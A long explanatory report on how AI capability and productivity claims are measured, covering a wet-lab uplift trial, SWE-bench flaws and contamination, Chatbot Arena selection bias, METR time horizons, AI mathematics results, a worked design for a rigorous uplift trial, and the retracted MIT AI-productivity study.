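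In Active Site's trial, AI sometimes gave bad advice even on work that needed no manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe how researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND went through the AI group's chats and notebooks. They concentrated on a step in the DNA task in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having made the right request. But many had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and the notebooks revealed what they went on to use:

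| AI group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate among people who could have succeeded was therefore 12 of 29 (41%), rather than 12 of 56 (21%). A lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. If better advice had put all 60 people in a position to succeed, and 41% had done so, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice may have been more capable than the rest. Judging how much bad advice affected the comparison would also require the same recount for the internet group, whose members could have chosen wrongly on their own.

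### Newer models and more skilled users

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its results have become more dated with every release since. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. Their findings are good evidence that the advice has improved, but researchers would have to run the trial again to learn how novices use it.

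Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. More practice could have increased the benefit, but within the AI group, people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Some critics object that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts ask better questions and can recognize bad answers, so they should benefit from a new model earlier, and a trial of novices may detect the danger late. Past attackers also included trained scientists. The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts, so a small benefit to each could add up to a larger danger. The two arguments concern different risks, and evidence about one group cannot settle the question for the other.

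One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), acknowledges that it directly tested only one danger, that AI could let novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Trials with experts will be harder because experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when a team is trying something new instead of following an established procedure. Researchers can account for differences in skill by having each expert do matched tasks with and without AI, as METR did with programmers. Active Site plans to repeat its method and thinks it could extend it to people at other skill levels, such as doctoral students.

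Some of the trial's conditions gave participants an advantage over a real attacker, and others put them at a disadvantage. Participants had a working laboratory and ready-made materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. But they could not ask other people for help, had only eight weeks, and worked for hourly pay and a bonus. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse does not rule out uplift on routes a study left out.

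### From a trial to a safeguard

Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The trial's interval excludes the 15-point gain that the overall medians imply, so the trial gave useful information even though it could not show that AI has no effect.

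The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. Small changes in both directions make sense, because an attacker would need more than success in the laboratory.

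Companies cannot easily wait for such evidence. The trial took Active Site's team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The METR article therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Companies should also build and practise their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since good filters take months to develop. The plan works only if a company can tighten safeguards after a release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model to their own computers.

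## Benchmark scores as evidence of capability

Active Site's trial measured what people could do with AI. Most claims about AI concern the model alone, and developers usually support them with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration also relied on benchmarks. Researchers can score a model without a control group, but its score can rise without any improvement in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. This can happen if the model's training included the benchmark's tasks or very similar ones, just as people who practised the dual n-back got much better at it without becoming more intelligent.

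### Flawed tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the project's code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies automatic tests based on the original human fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having experts remove faulty problems from a larger set, and AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released models.

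In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions, in one case because they looked for a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

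The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI audited. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had estimated. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

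Some models have had a benchmark's questions or answers in their training data, which researchers call *contamination*. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. Those 31 problems added 6.2 percentage points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

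OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they remembered. For some problems, each model could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the description. GPT-5 was looking for the worst cases and had up to 15 rounds of questions per problem, so the results show that contamination exists but not how much it raised any model's score. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, since flawed tests lower them and leaked answers raise them, so a reader can't tell from a score of 80% which fault had the larger effect.

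OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination. Replacing a benchmark does not remove the underlying difficulty, though. OpenAI later reported similar flaws in other coding tasks. It explained that programmers write problem descriptions and tests for colleagues they can talk to, so the descriptions and tests often don't match when used as an exam.

### What maintainers would accept

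Code that passes the tests may still not be good enough to use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would any contribution. METR also included 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes.

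The human fixes serve as a control group because they show how often these reviewers reject good work. METR therefore scaled the AI results so that the human fixes' acceptance rate of 68% counted as a full score, and a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7, an interval of about 19 to 30). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, but others broke another part of the program or failed to solve the problem.

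METR warns against reading this result as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. In METR's first trial with programmers, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, even though models could then solve about half of the SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR calls that slowdown "slightly less surprising" in light of the maintainers' decisions.

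### Choosing the best of 27 entries

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The votes produce ratings, much as wins and losses do in chess, and companies advertise a high place on the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before it released its Llama 4 models that April. Companies could test variants this way without publishing the scores of those that did badly.

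Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 rating points because the number of votes was limited. The top variant would on average score about 20 points above its true level by luck alone. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real, and a fresh round of votes on that variant would remove the bias from selecting the highest score. Publishing only the winner's first score repeats Quincy Bioscience's mistake with its Prevagen subgroups.

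Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, so its researchers had an interest in the outcome. The website's operators replied that every developer was free to submit more models. This may answer the complaint that the rules favored large companies, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the best score. A further problem in Meta's case was that the second-place Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked about 30 places lower.

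### Measuring models in human time

A score of 80% is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how difficult the questions are. METR tried to solve this problem by measuring difficulty in human time. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the method:

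1. METR times software engineers on each task, typically about four people per task, and averages the successful attempts. If it can't get a good measurement, an expert estimates the time. Estimates supplied 29% of the times in the 228-task version.
2. Each model attempts the same tasks several times, and a program scores the results.
3. A statistical model relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

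log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β·log₂ *t*

Here α reflects the model's ability and β is how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half where the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, suppose a model has an 8-hour horizon, and its odds halve each time the task gets twice as long:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
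|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The same model has an 80% time horizon of only two hours. The calculation doesn't include the time the model spends on a task, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for eight hours.

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At the newer rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

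### Disputes about the human times

The 27-hour figure depends on the people METR timed and on experts' guesses. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the original study recruited its testers mainly through METR's professional network and paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. In a side test on METR's own code, engineers who knew the code were 5 to 18 times as fast as the hired testers. If a specialist needs one hour for a task that took the testers five, a model that completes it has done one hour of specialist work.

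The usual reply is that such errors don't affect the trend. If every human time were three times too long, correcting them would cut every horizon by two-thirds and leave the doubling time the same. Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't uniform, since expertise may save more time on long tasks than on short ones. That would make the growth look faster than it is.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual differences between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons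 by 28% to 47%, so not all the errors overstate the models' capability. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger testers had done the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier to achieve than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on the chart. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time. This weakens comparisons among models from a few years ago more than among recent ones, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth.

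### Why measurement is getting harder

By early 2026 the best models could do almost everything in METR's task suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained few tasks long enough to show where the model began to fail. Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 forty-hour tasks, for example, would take 4,000 hours.

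Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update added longer tasks, but that most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates. The title exaggerates, since 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour days.

The update also added tasks that require judgment and have no answer key. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few such tasks and no natural unit for scoring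 them, so it can't reliably predict how fast models will improve.

Companies use automatic scoring to train models as well as test them, rewarding answers that a program can check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on several measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the kinds of work in which models improve fastest. As with far transfer in brain training, researchers have to measure separately whether the gains extend to other work.

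*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI and Google data on the tasks their own employees give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. The gap is too large to ignore, but an 80% threshold is harsh when the work is messy. If a fifth of employees' requests were impossible or too vague to carry out, no model could succeed more than 80% of the time even on the shortest tasks, and its horizon would shrink to almost nothing. The extrapolated horizons also come from an index that combines many benchmarks, not from direct measurements by METR.

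### Two announcements in mathematics

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called this a misrepresentation. The site had marked the problems "open" because Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found correct solutions that mathematicians had already published. Finding obscure papers is useful, but it is a different ability from proving something new.

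A year later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs written in the formal language of a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. Anyone can rerun the checker and get the same result. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but that takes far less work than checking a long argument line by line.

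A machine-checked proof of an open problem is much stronger evidence than anything brain-training companies had, and it doesn't need a trial. Even Hardy's large trial of Lumosity left doubts about dropouts and expectations. Those doubts don't apply to a valid proof, because it does not depend on an average over people, and belief in the model cannot make a false step pass the checker. If the problem really was open, mathematicians working without the model had not solved it, which provides a comparison, and the model cannot have memorized a full solution from its training data. Someone still has to search the literature to establish that the problem was open, and that step went wrong in 2025.

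Selective reporting is also less of a problem with proofs. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A company that tests a supplement 4,000 times will find many false successes, but a valid proof remains valid however many other attempts failed. The failures do matter for estimating how often the model succeeds. It solved or made partial progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems, or about 9%.

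Mathematicians have to check the roughly 400 manuscripts without computer-checkable proofs by reading them. This takes longer than a computer check and misses more mistakes, but a reader who finds an error can point to the exact line.

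## What a rigorous uplift study should require

A computer-checked proof shows what a model can do, but not whether someone who uses the model gets more work done. Measuring that takes an uplift study, and researchers now have two detailed sources of advice on running one. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, pair nine difficulties described by their 16 interviewees with nine possible remedies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines, mostly adapted from medicine, psychology and economics, under five principles. According to these principles, a study should measure what the claim is about, show that AI caused the difference, state which people and tasks the result covers, produce precise enough estimates, and let others check it.

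Both are provisional. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, and nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better. The advice is easiest to judge when applied to a single claim. Suppose a company advertises that its assistant "makes analysts 30 percent more productive", and its only evidence is a survey of its users.

### Whose work, and compared with what

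The claim is too vague to test. Suppose the company sells mainly to banks, whose credit analysts write memos on whether a business can repay a loan. The guidelines include a template for specifying the people, the type of AI access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. Using it, the company might write: "Among credit analysts at mid-sized banks, access to version 3 of the assistant raises the number of acceptable memos finished in eight weeks by 30%, compared with the bank's current software." This precision narrows what the company can advertise, because a trial of credit analysts would not entitle it to make promises to lawyers.

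One of Paskov's interviewees studied AI in legal work with law students because practicing lawyers' time cost too much. Finance students would also be cheaper to recruit than professionals, but a trial of students might exaggerate the benefit to professionals, since less experienced developers gained more from GitHub Copilot. Skill with AI matters too. Another interviewee expected complete beginners to gain little until they had spent months learning to use the tools. The guidelines therefore recommend measuring participants' skill at the work and with AI before the trial, and balancing both across the groups.

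The company also has to choose what the control group may use, because the size of the gain depends on that choice, as it did with the spelling checker. A comparison with analysts who keep their present tools, including any chatbot the bank already allows, shows what a bank would gain by buying the assistant. A bank that has already decided to buy something would learn more from a comparison with a rival product. Paskov and colleagues recommend naming the technology that the AI replaces.

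Letting the control group keep its present tools should also reduce refusals. METR's programmers refused to give up AI they already relied on, but these analysts would only have to wait for something new. However, the trial can't measure AI's total effect on analysts. Small gains could add up unnoticed, which one interviewee compared to slowly boiling a frog. If four yearly trials each find a 10% gain over the previous year's tools, every result looks modest, but the total gain is 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). Adding a second control group with no AI would measure the total, but it would require more people, and some would refuse to work without AI.

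### Scoring the work without knowing who had AI

The number of memos is a poor outcome by itself because analysts with the assistant could choose easier companies or write worse memos. The bank can prevent them from choosing easier companies by giving each analyst a list of companies before anyone knows who will get the assistant. It needs graders to check the quality of the memos. Some programmers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their finished work, such as how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI, which the time they recorded could not show.

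In the invented trial, senior credit officers from other banks score a random sample of five memos from each analyst as acceptable or not, using criteria that the researchers wrote beforehand. The researchers first remove names and formatting and shuffle the memos. A second officer also scores some of them, because a difference between groups means little if two experts often disagree about the same memo. The guidelines suggest requiring an agreement score above 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Graders may recognize AI's prose style, so the researchers should also test whether the scoring is really blind by asking the graders to guess which memos had AI help.

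The primary outcome is then the estimated number of acceptable memos per analyst over eight weeks. The researchers publicly register this outcome and their planned analysis before the trial. This takes little effort and keeps the company from switching afterwards to whichever measure gave the best result. The researchers also name a harm to watch for, such as an analyst failing to notice a large debt. The guidelines recommend measuring harms the same way in both groups and reporting all of them, whether or not the differences are significant.

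### Forecasts from people who know they have AI

Analysts will know whether they have an assistant, since no sham could hide it. The guidelines recommend giving the control group a similar-looking program with its AI features switched off. This would make sense for researchers who want to isolate the AI's effect, because a better screen layout could otherwise produce part of the gain. It is less useful to a bank, which would be buying the layout along with the AI.

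According to Paskov's team, how to treat enthusiasm for AI depends on the research question. It is a source of error in a study of what a model can do, but it may be part of the normal effect of a product in an office. Enthusiasm can fade, though, which complicates the second view. Eight weeks is long enough for some of the novelty to wear off, and the researchers can report the last two weeks separately.

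Whichever question they choose, the researchers should take a few minutes to ask all participants before the trial how much they expect the assistant to help, and at the end how much they think it did. The first answers show whether the groups began with equal expectations, and the gap between the final answers and the measured effect shows how far to trust the company's survey. One interviewee also proposed asking decision-makers in advance how well the test represents the real problem and what they would conclude from each possible result. Committing to an interpretation beforehand will make it harder for them to explain away a result they dislike.

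### Tasks, people or teams

The researchers can randomly assign each memo, each analyst or each team.

Assigning individual memos to conditions gives the most precise estimate with the fewest people, because each analyst works under both conditions. But analysts may carry something over from one condition to the other, such as a template the assistant wrote, and they may withhold memos from the study, as METR's programmers withheld tasks. Assigning analysts avoids both problems, though colleagues who sit together share tricks and files. Assigning whole teams limits that sharing but requires more people, because teammates resemble each other, as classmates did in Google's trial in Sierra Leone.

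A trial that randomizes teams needs about 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ times as many analysts as one that randomizes individuals, where *m* is the size of each team and ρ is the share of the variation in output that comes from differences between teams. With teams of eight and ρ of 0.1, the trial needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many analysts.

### How many analysts

A trial should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would change someone's decision. Suppose analysts at these banks finish an average of 40 acceptable memos in eight weeks, with a standard deviation of 16. A 30% gain is 12 memos, or 0.75 standard deviations. But if the assistant, including training and extra checking, costs the bank 8% of an analyst's pay, an 8% gain would just cover that cost. That gain is 3.2 memos, or only 0.2 standard deviations.

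*Power* is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if the true effect is a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rate of success *p*₁ that rises to *p*₂, the formula becomes

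*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The guidelines ask for a stricter threshold of 0.005 when a study makes a new claim about AI's impact, which replaces 1.96 with 2.81.

| Effect to detect | People per group, threshold 0.05 | People per group, threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 standard deviations (the advertised 30%) | 28 | 48 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | 300 |
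| 0.2 standard deviations (an 8% gain) | 390 | 670 |
| Success rising from 5% to 10% | 430 | 730 |

If the advertisement were true, 28 analysts in each group would probably be enough to show that the assistant helps, but too few to support the advertised figure. The 95% interval around an observed 30% would run from about 9% to 51%. With about 400 in each group, it would run from about 24% to 36%.

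The last row applies to trials like Active Site's, which had fewer than 80 people per group. Most of the interviewees' studies were of similar size, with a median of 110 participants. Researchers who split 110 people evenly into two groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any gain in the 2026 trials of AI tutors. Paskov's team left statistical precision out of their framework because the interviewees mostly raised other concerns. This seems a serious gap in the interviewees' advice, since their own studies were so small.

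Some of the guidelines' statistical advice is questionable. They recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nothing better is known. Many real effects are smaller, so this is not the conservative choice they call it. Their stricter significance threshold makes sense for a seller's claim of benefit, but in a safety trial it makes a real danger easier to miss, the same drawback Marcus saw in OpenAI's correction for multiple tests. Their suggestion to test whether an effect is small enough to ignore suits a safety trial better.

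The bank's own records can make the trial cheaper. If analysts' output last year predicts this year's with a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for it removes about half the variation (0.7² = 0.49). The plan then looks like this:

| Step | Analysts per group |
|---|---|
| Detect an 8% gain | 390 |
| Adjust for last year's output | 200 |
| Assign whole teams of eight | 340 |
| Allow for 15% leaving | 400 |

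The trial needs 800 analysts in 100 teams. Grading five memos from each analyst, at half an hour per memo, takes 2,000 hours. Having a second person grade a fifth of the memos adds 400 hours. At $100 an hour, the grading costs $240,000.

A trial of this size could still miss a harm. Suppose that 5% of analysts normally make a serious error during the eight weeks and that the assistant raises this to 10%. Last year's output doesn't help predict such errors, and if they cluster within teams as much as output does, the trial has only about an even chance of detecting the increase. The company should report this limitation instead of saying that it found no significant rise in errors. Detecting a difference between the effects on juniors and seniors takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

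### Refusal, dropout and leakage

Recruiting extra people makes up for the precision lost when analysts leave, but it doesn't correct the bias. If the control group's busiest analysts leave because they feel cheated, those who remain are no longer comparable to the group with the assistant. Promising the control group access to the assistant after the trial may keep more of them in it, and the guidelines suggest doing so for fairness. The researchers can also get output figures from the bank for analysts who stopped answering surveys, though not for those who left the bank.

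Leakage, in which the control group uses the AI, is a bigger problem in uplift studies than in most drug trials. One interviewee pointed out that control patients usually can't obtain the experimental drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. If a fifth of the control group finds an equally good assistant and a tenth of the treatment group never uses the one it has, the difference in use between the groups is 90% − 20% = 70 percentage points. A true 8% gain would then appear as 5.6%, and the researchers would need about twice as many people to detect it (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

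Preventing leakage is much cheaper than recruiting another 800 analysts. The interviewees suggested blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and letting participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Strong rewards for good work can give the control group a reason to cheat.

Researchers should not drop the people who broke the rules, since those people may differ from the rest. The guidelines call for a main analysis that compares everyone by the group they were assigned to, which statisticians call *intention to treat*. The result, 5.6%, estimates what a bank gains by buying a license for every analyst, including those who ignore the assistant. Researchers can also divide that result by the difference in use between the groups (5.6 / 0.7 = 8%) to estimate the effect on people who use the assistant because they were given access.

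### Keeping the model still

Paskov's team judged eight of the nine difficulties to be familiar problems that language models make worse or harder to solve. The exception was that the treatment can change without notice. One interviewee had planned a cybersecurity study around models that could run code and install software, then found that what appeared to be the same model was refusing far more requests.

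A product change during a trial does not spoil the comparison between groups if it reaches everyone at once, but the trial measures a changing product instead of a single version. A change that reaches only some participants is worse, because people in the same group no longer get the same treatment.

In the invented trial, the company freezes version 3 for eight weeks and records its settings and instructions. A seller can easily do this when testing its own product, but outside researchers depend on the developer's cooperation. The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee that a version would stay available for the length of a study. Freezing the version also means that participants work with an aging tool, which is one reason to prefer an eight-week trial to a year-long one.

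### A trial that apparently never happened

Researchers should publish their results with anonymized data and analysis code so that other people can look for mistakes. The guidelines cite research in the social and behavioral sciences in which only about a third of reanalyses came close to the original estimate, and about half of published claims held up with new data. About a quarter of papers contained significant coding errors, even in fields where journals require authors to share data and code. Researchers should also publish null results, because otherwise a company could run five trials and publish only the best.

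Checking the analysis is not enough if the data are invented. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released what looked like one of the best studies of AI at work. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering new materials, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation. The best researchers reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

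The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor praised the study. It had much of what an uplift study needs, including random assignment, a large sample, real work and outcomes that did not depend on how people felt. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it.

In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Elkan knew of only two American materials companies with so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and thought that a company with such a valuable tool would boast about it. Acemoglu and Autor looked into the paper and took it to MIT's discipline committee. That May, MIT announced in *Assuring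 an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the author was no longer at the university. Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing its findings.

Corning and 3M told the Wall Street Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared any data. A United Nations agency that settles web domain disputes found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered a domain using Corning's name. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that only the agreement to use them was fake, but Dugan and Lahart conclude that the whole study appears to be invented. They also found that the number of research teams fell from 421 to 221 between drafts, while the share of ideas coming from AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57%.

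Some warning signs were visible to people with the right knowledge, but the paper's first readers were mostly economists. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, by a blogger with a background in materials science, pointed out that nearly all of the paper's results were clear and highly significant, which is rare in a real workplace. The paper also used a single measure of novelty for metals, polymers and other materials that would be very hard to compare. However, the blogger had not read the paper when it came out, wrote the post on the day MIT disowned it, and admits that hindsight helped.

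Open data would not necessarily have exposed the problem, because code run on an invented spreadsheet gives the same answer every time. The guidelines recommend that an outsider confirm that the materials are available, that the code reproduces the results and that the plan predates the data. Those checks are worthwhile, but a careful forger could pass the first two. Someone other than the researcher, such as a journal editor, should also ask the company to confirm that the trial took place, in confidence if necessary. Ethics approval leaves a separate record. According to an editor's note from The Atlantic, the archive hosting the paper cited incomplete ethics requirements and doubts about the data when it removed the paper.

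In the hypothetical trial, a statistician outside the company assigns the teams, each bank sends its output figures directly to the statistician, and a named person at each bank confirms how many analysts took part. This adds a few days of work to a trial that takes months.

### Who runs it, and what the report must contain

The assistant's maker should pay for the trial, because it profits from the claim, but it should not control the result. A university team could hold the data and have a contractual right to publish. One interviewee recommended such contracts, though researchers who need a developer's cooperation may have little power to insist on them. Under the guidelines, the team would also disclose free access to the company's models as support. Some details of a study on weapons or hacking have to stay secret, so Paskov's team suggest giving a fuller version to a small group of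 approved reviewers. That would be better than a public report from which the company has removed the most useful evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's.

Some researchers want uplift studies to adopt the reporting rules of medical trials. SPIRIT is a checklist for trial plans, and CONSORT is one for trial results. Both have versions for medical AI, and the CONSORT version adds 14 items, including the version of the algorithm. The main benefit of these checklists is that they make reports more complete. For example, CONSORT includes a diagram of how many people researchers screened, assigned, lost and analyzed, which would have drawn attention to the programmers missing from the averages in the first Copilot trial.

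Under international guidance on drug trials, researchers should also define exactly which effect they are estimating, including how they will account for people who stop treatment. In the invented trial, they would have to decide in advance whether the main result is the effect of giving analysts the assistant or the effect of using it. Reporting rules make flaws visible but don't prevent them. The guidelines' own review of these checklists also criticizes them for assuming that the treatment stays the same and that the setting is medical, with established regulators.

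### The result and its expiry date

Suppose the trial finds 12% more acceptable memos, with a 95% interval from 6% to 18%, and the analysts with the assistant believed it had made them 28% more productive. The trial contradicts the advertised 30%. The company could truthfully claim "about 12% more acceptable memos" for credit analysts at mid-sized banks, compared with their existing software. It could not promise that the assistant pays for itself, because the interval includes gains below the 8% needed to break even.

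The 12% figure will also go out of date. The company will replace version 3, analysts will get better at using AI, and the banks' ordinary software will get similar features. The first two changes would probably raise the gain and the last would lower it. Paskov's interviewees worried about all this but did not propose a rule for retiring old results. A reasonable rule would be to give the version and dates whenever the figure is used, and to stop using it after a year or when the company replaces the underlying model, whichever comes first. A quick test could show whether the new version is at least as good as the old one on the same memos, but the company would have to run another trial to claim a bigger gain for people.

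### When a full trial costs too much

A company that sells the assistant to 10,000 analysts for $4,000 a year each takes in $40 million a year and can afford this trial. A bank with 20 analysts can't run it, and the grading alone would cost more than the $80,000 a year the bank would spend on the assistant. A smaller study may also be more useful if a decision is due in three weeks or the model will be obsolete before the results arrive.

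METR listed several alternatives when its second trial ran into trouble, and one of Paskov's interviewees suggested using staggered product launches. Each is weak in a different way:

| Evidence | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial with high pay | Fewer people refuse or drop out | Misses slow learning and fading novelty |
| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold a task, and answers are easy to score | The tasks may not resemble normal work |
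| Launch in stages, with the order drawn by lot | Uses real work and costs little | The comparison ends when everyone has the tool |
| Usage records | Cover many people cheaply | Show what people did, not what they would have done without AI |
| Careful survey | Quick, and can cover work that nobody records | People misjudge how much AI helps |

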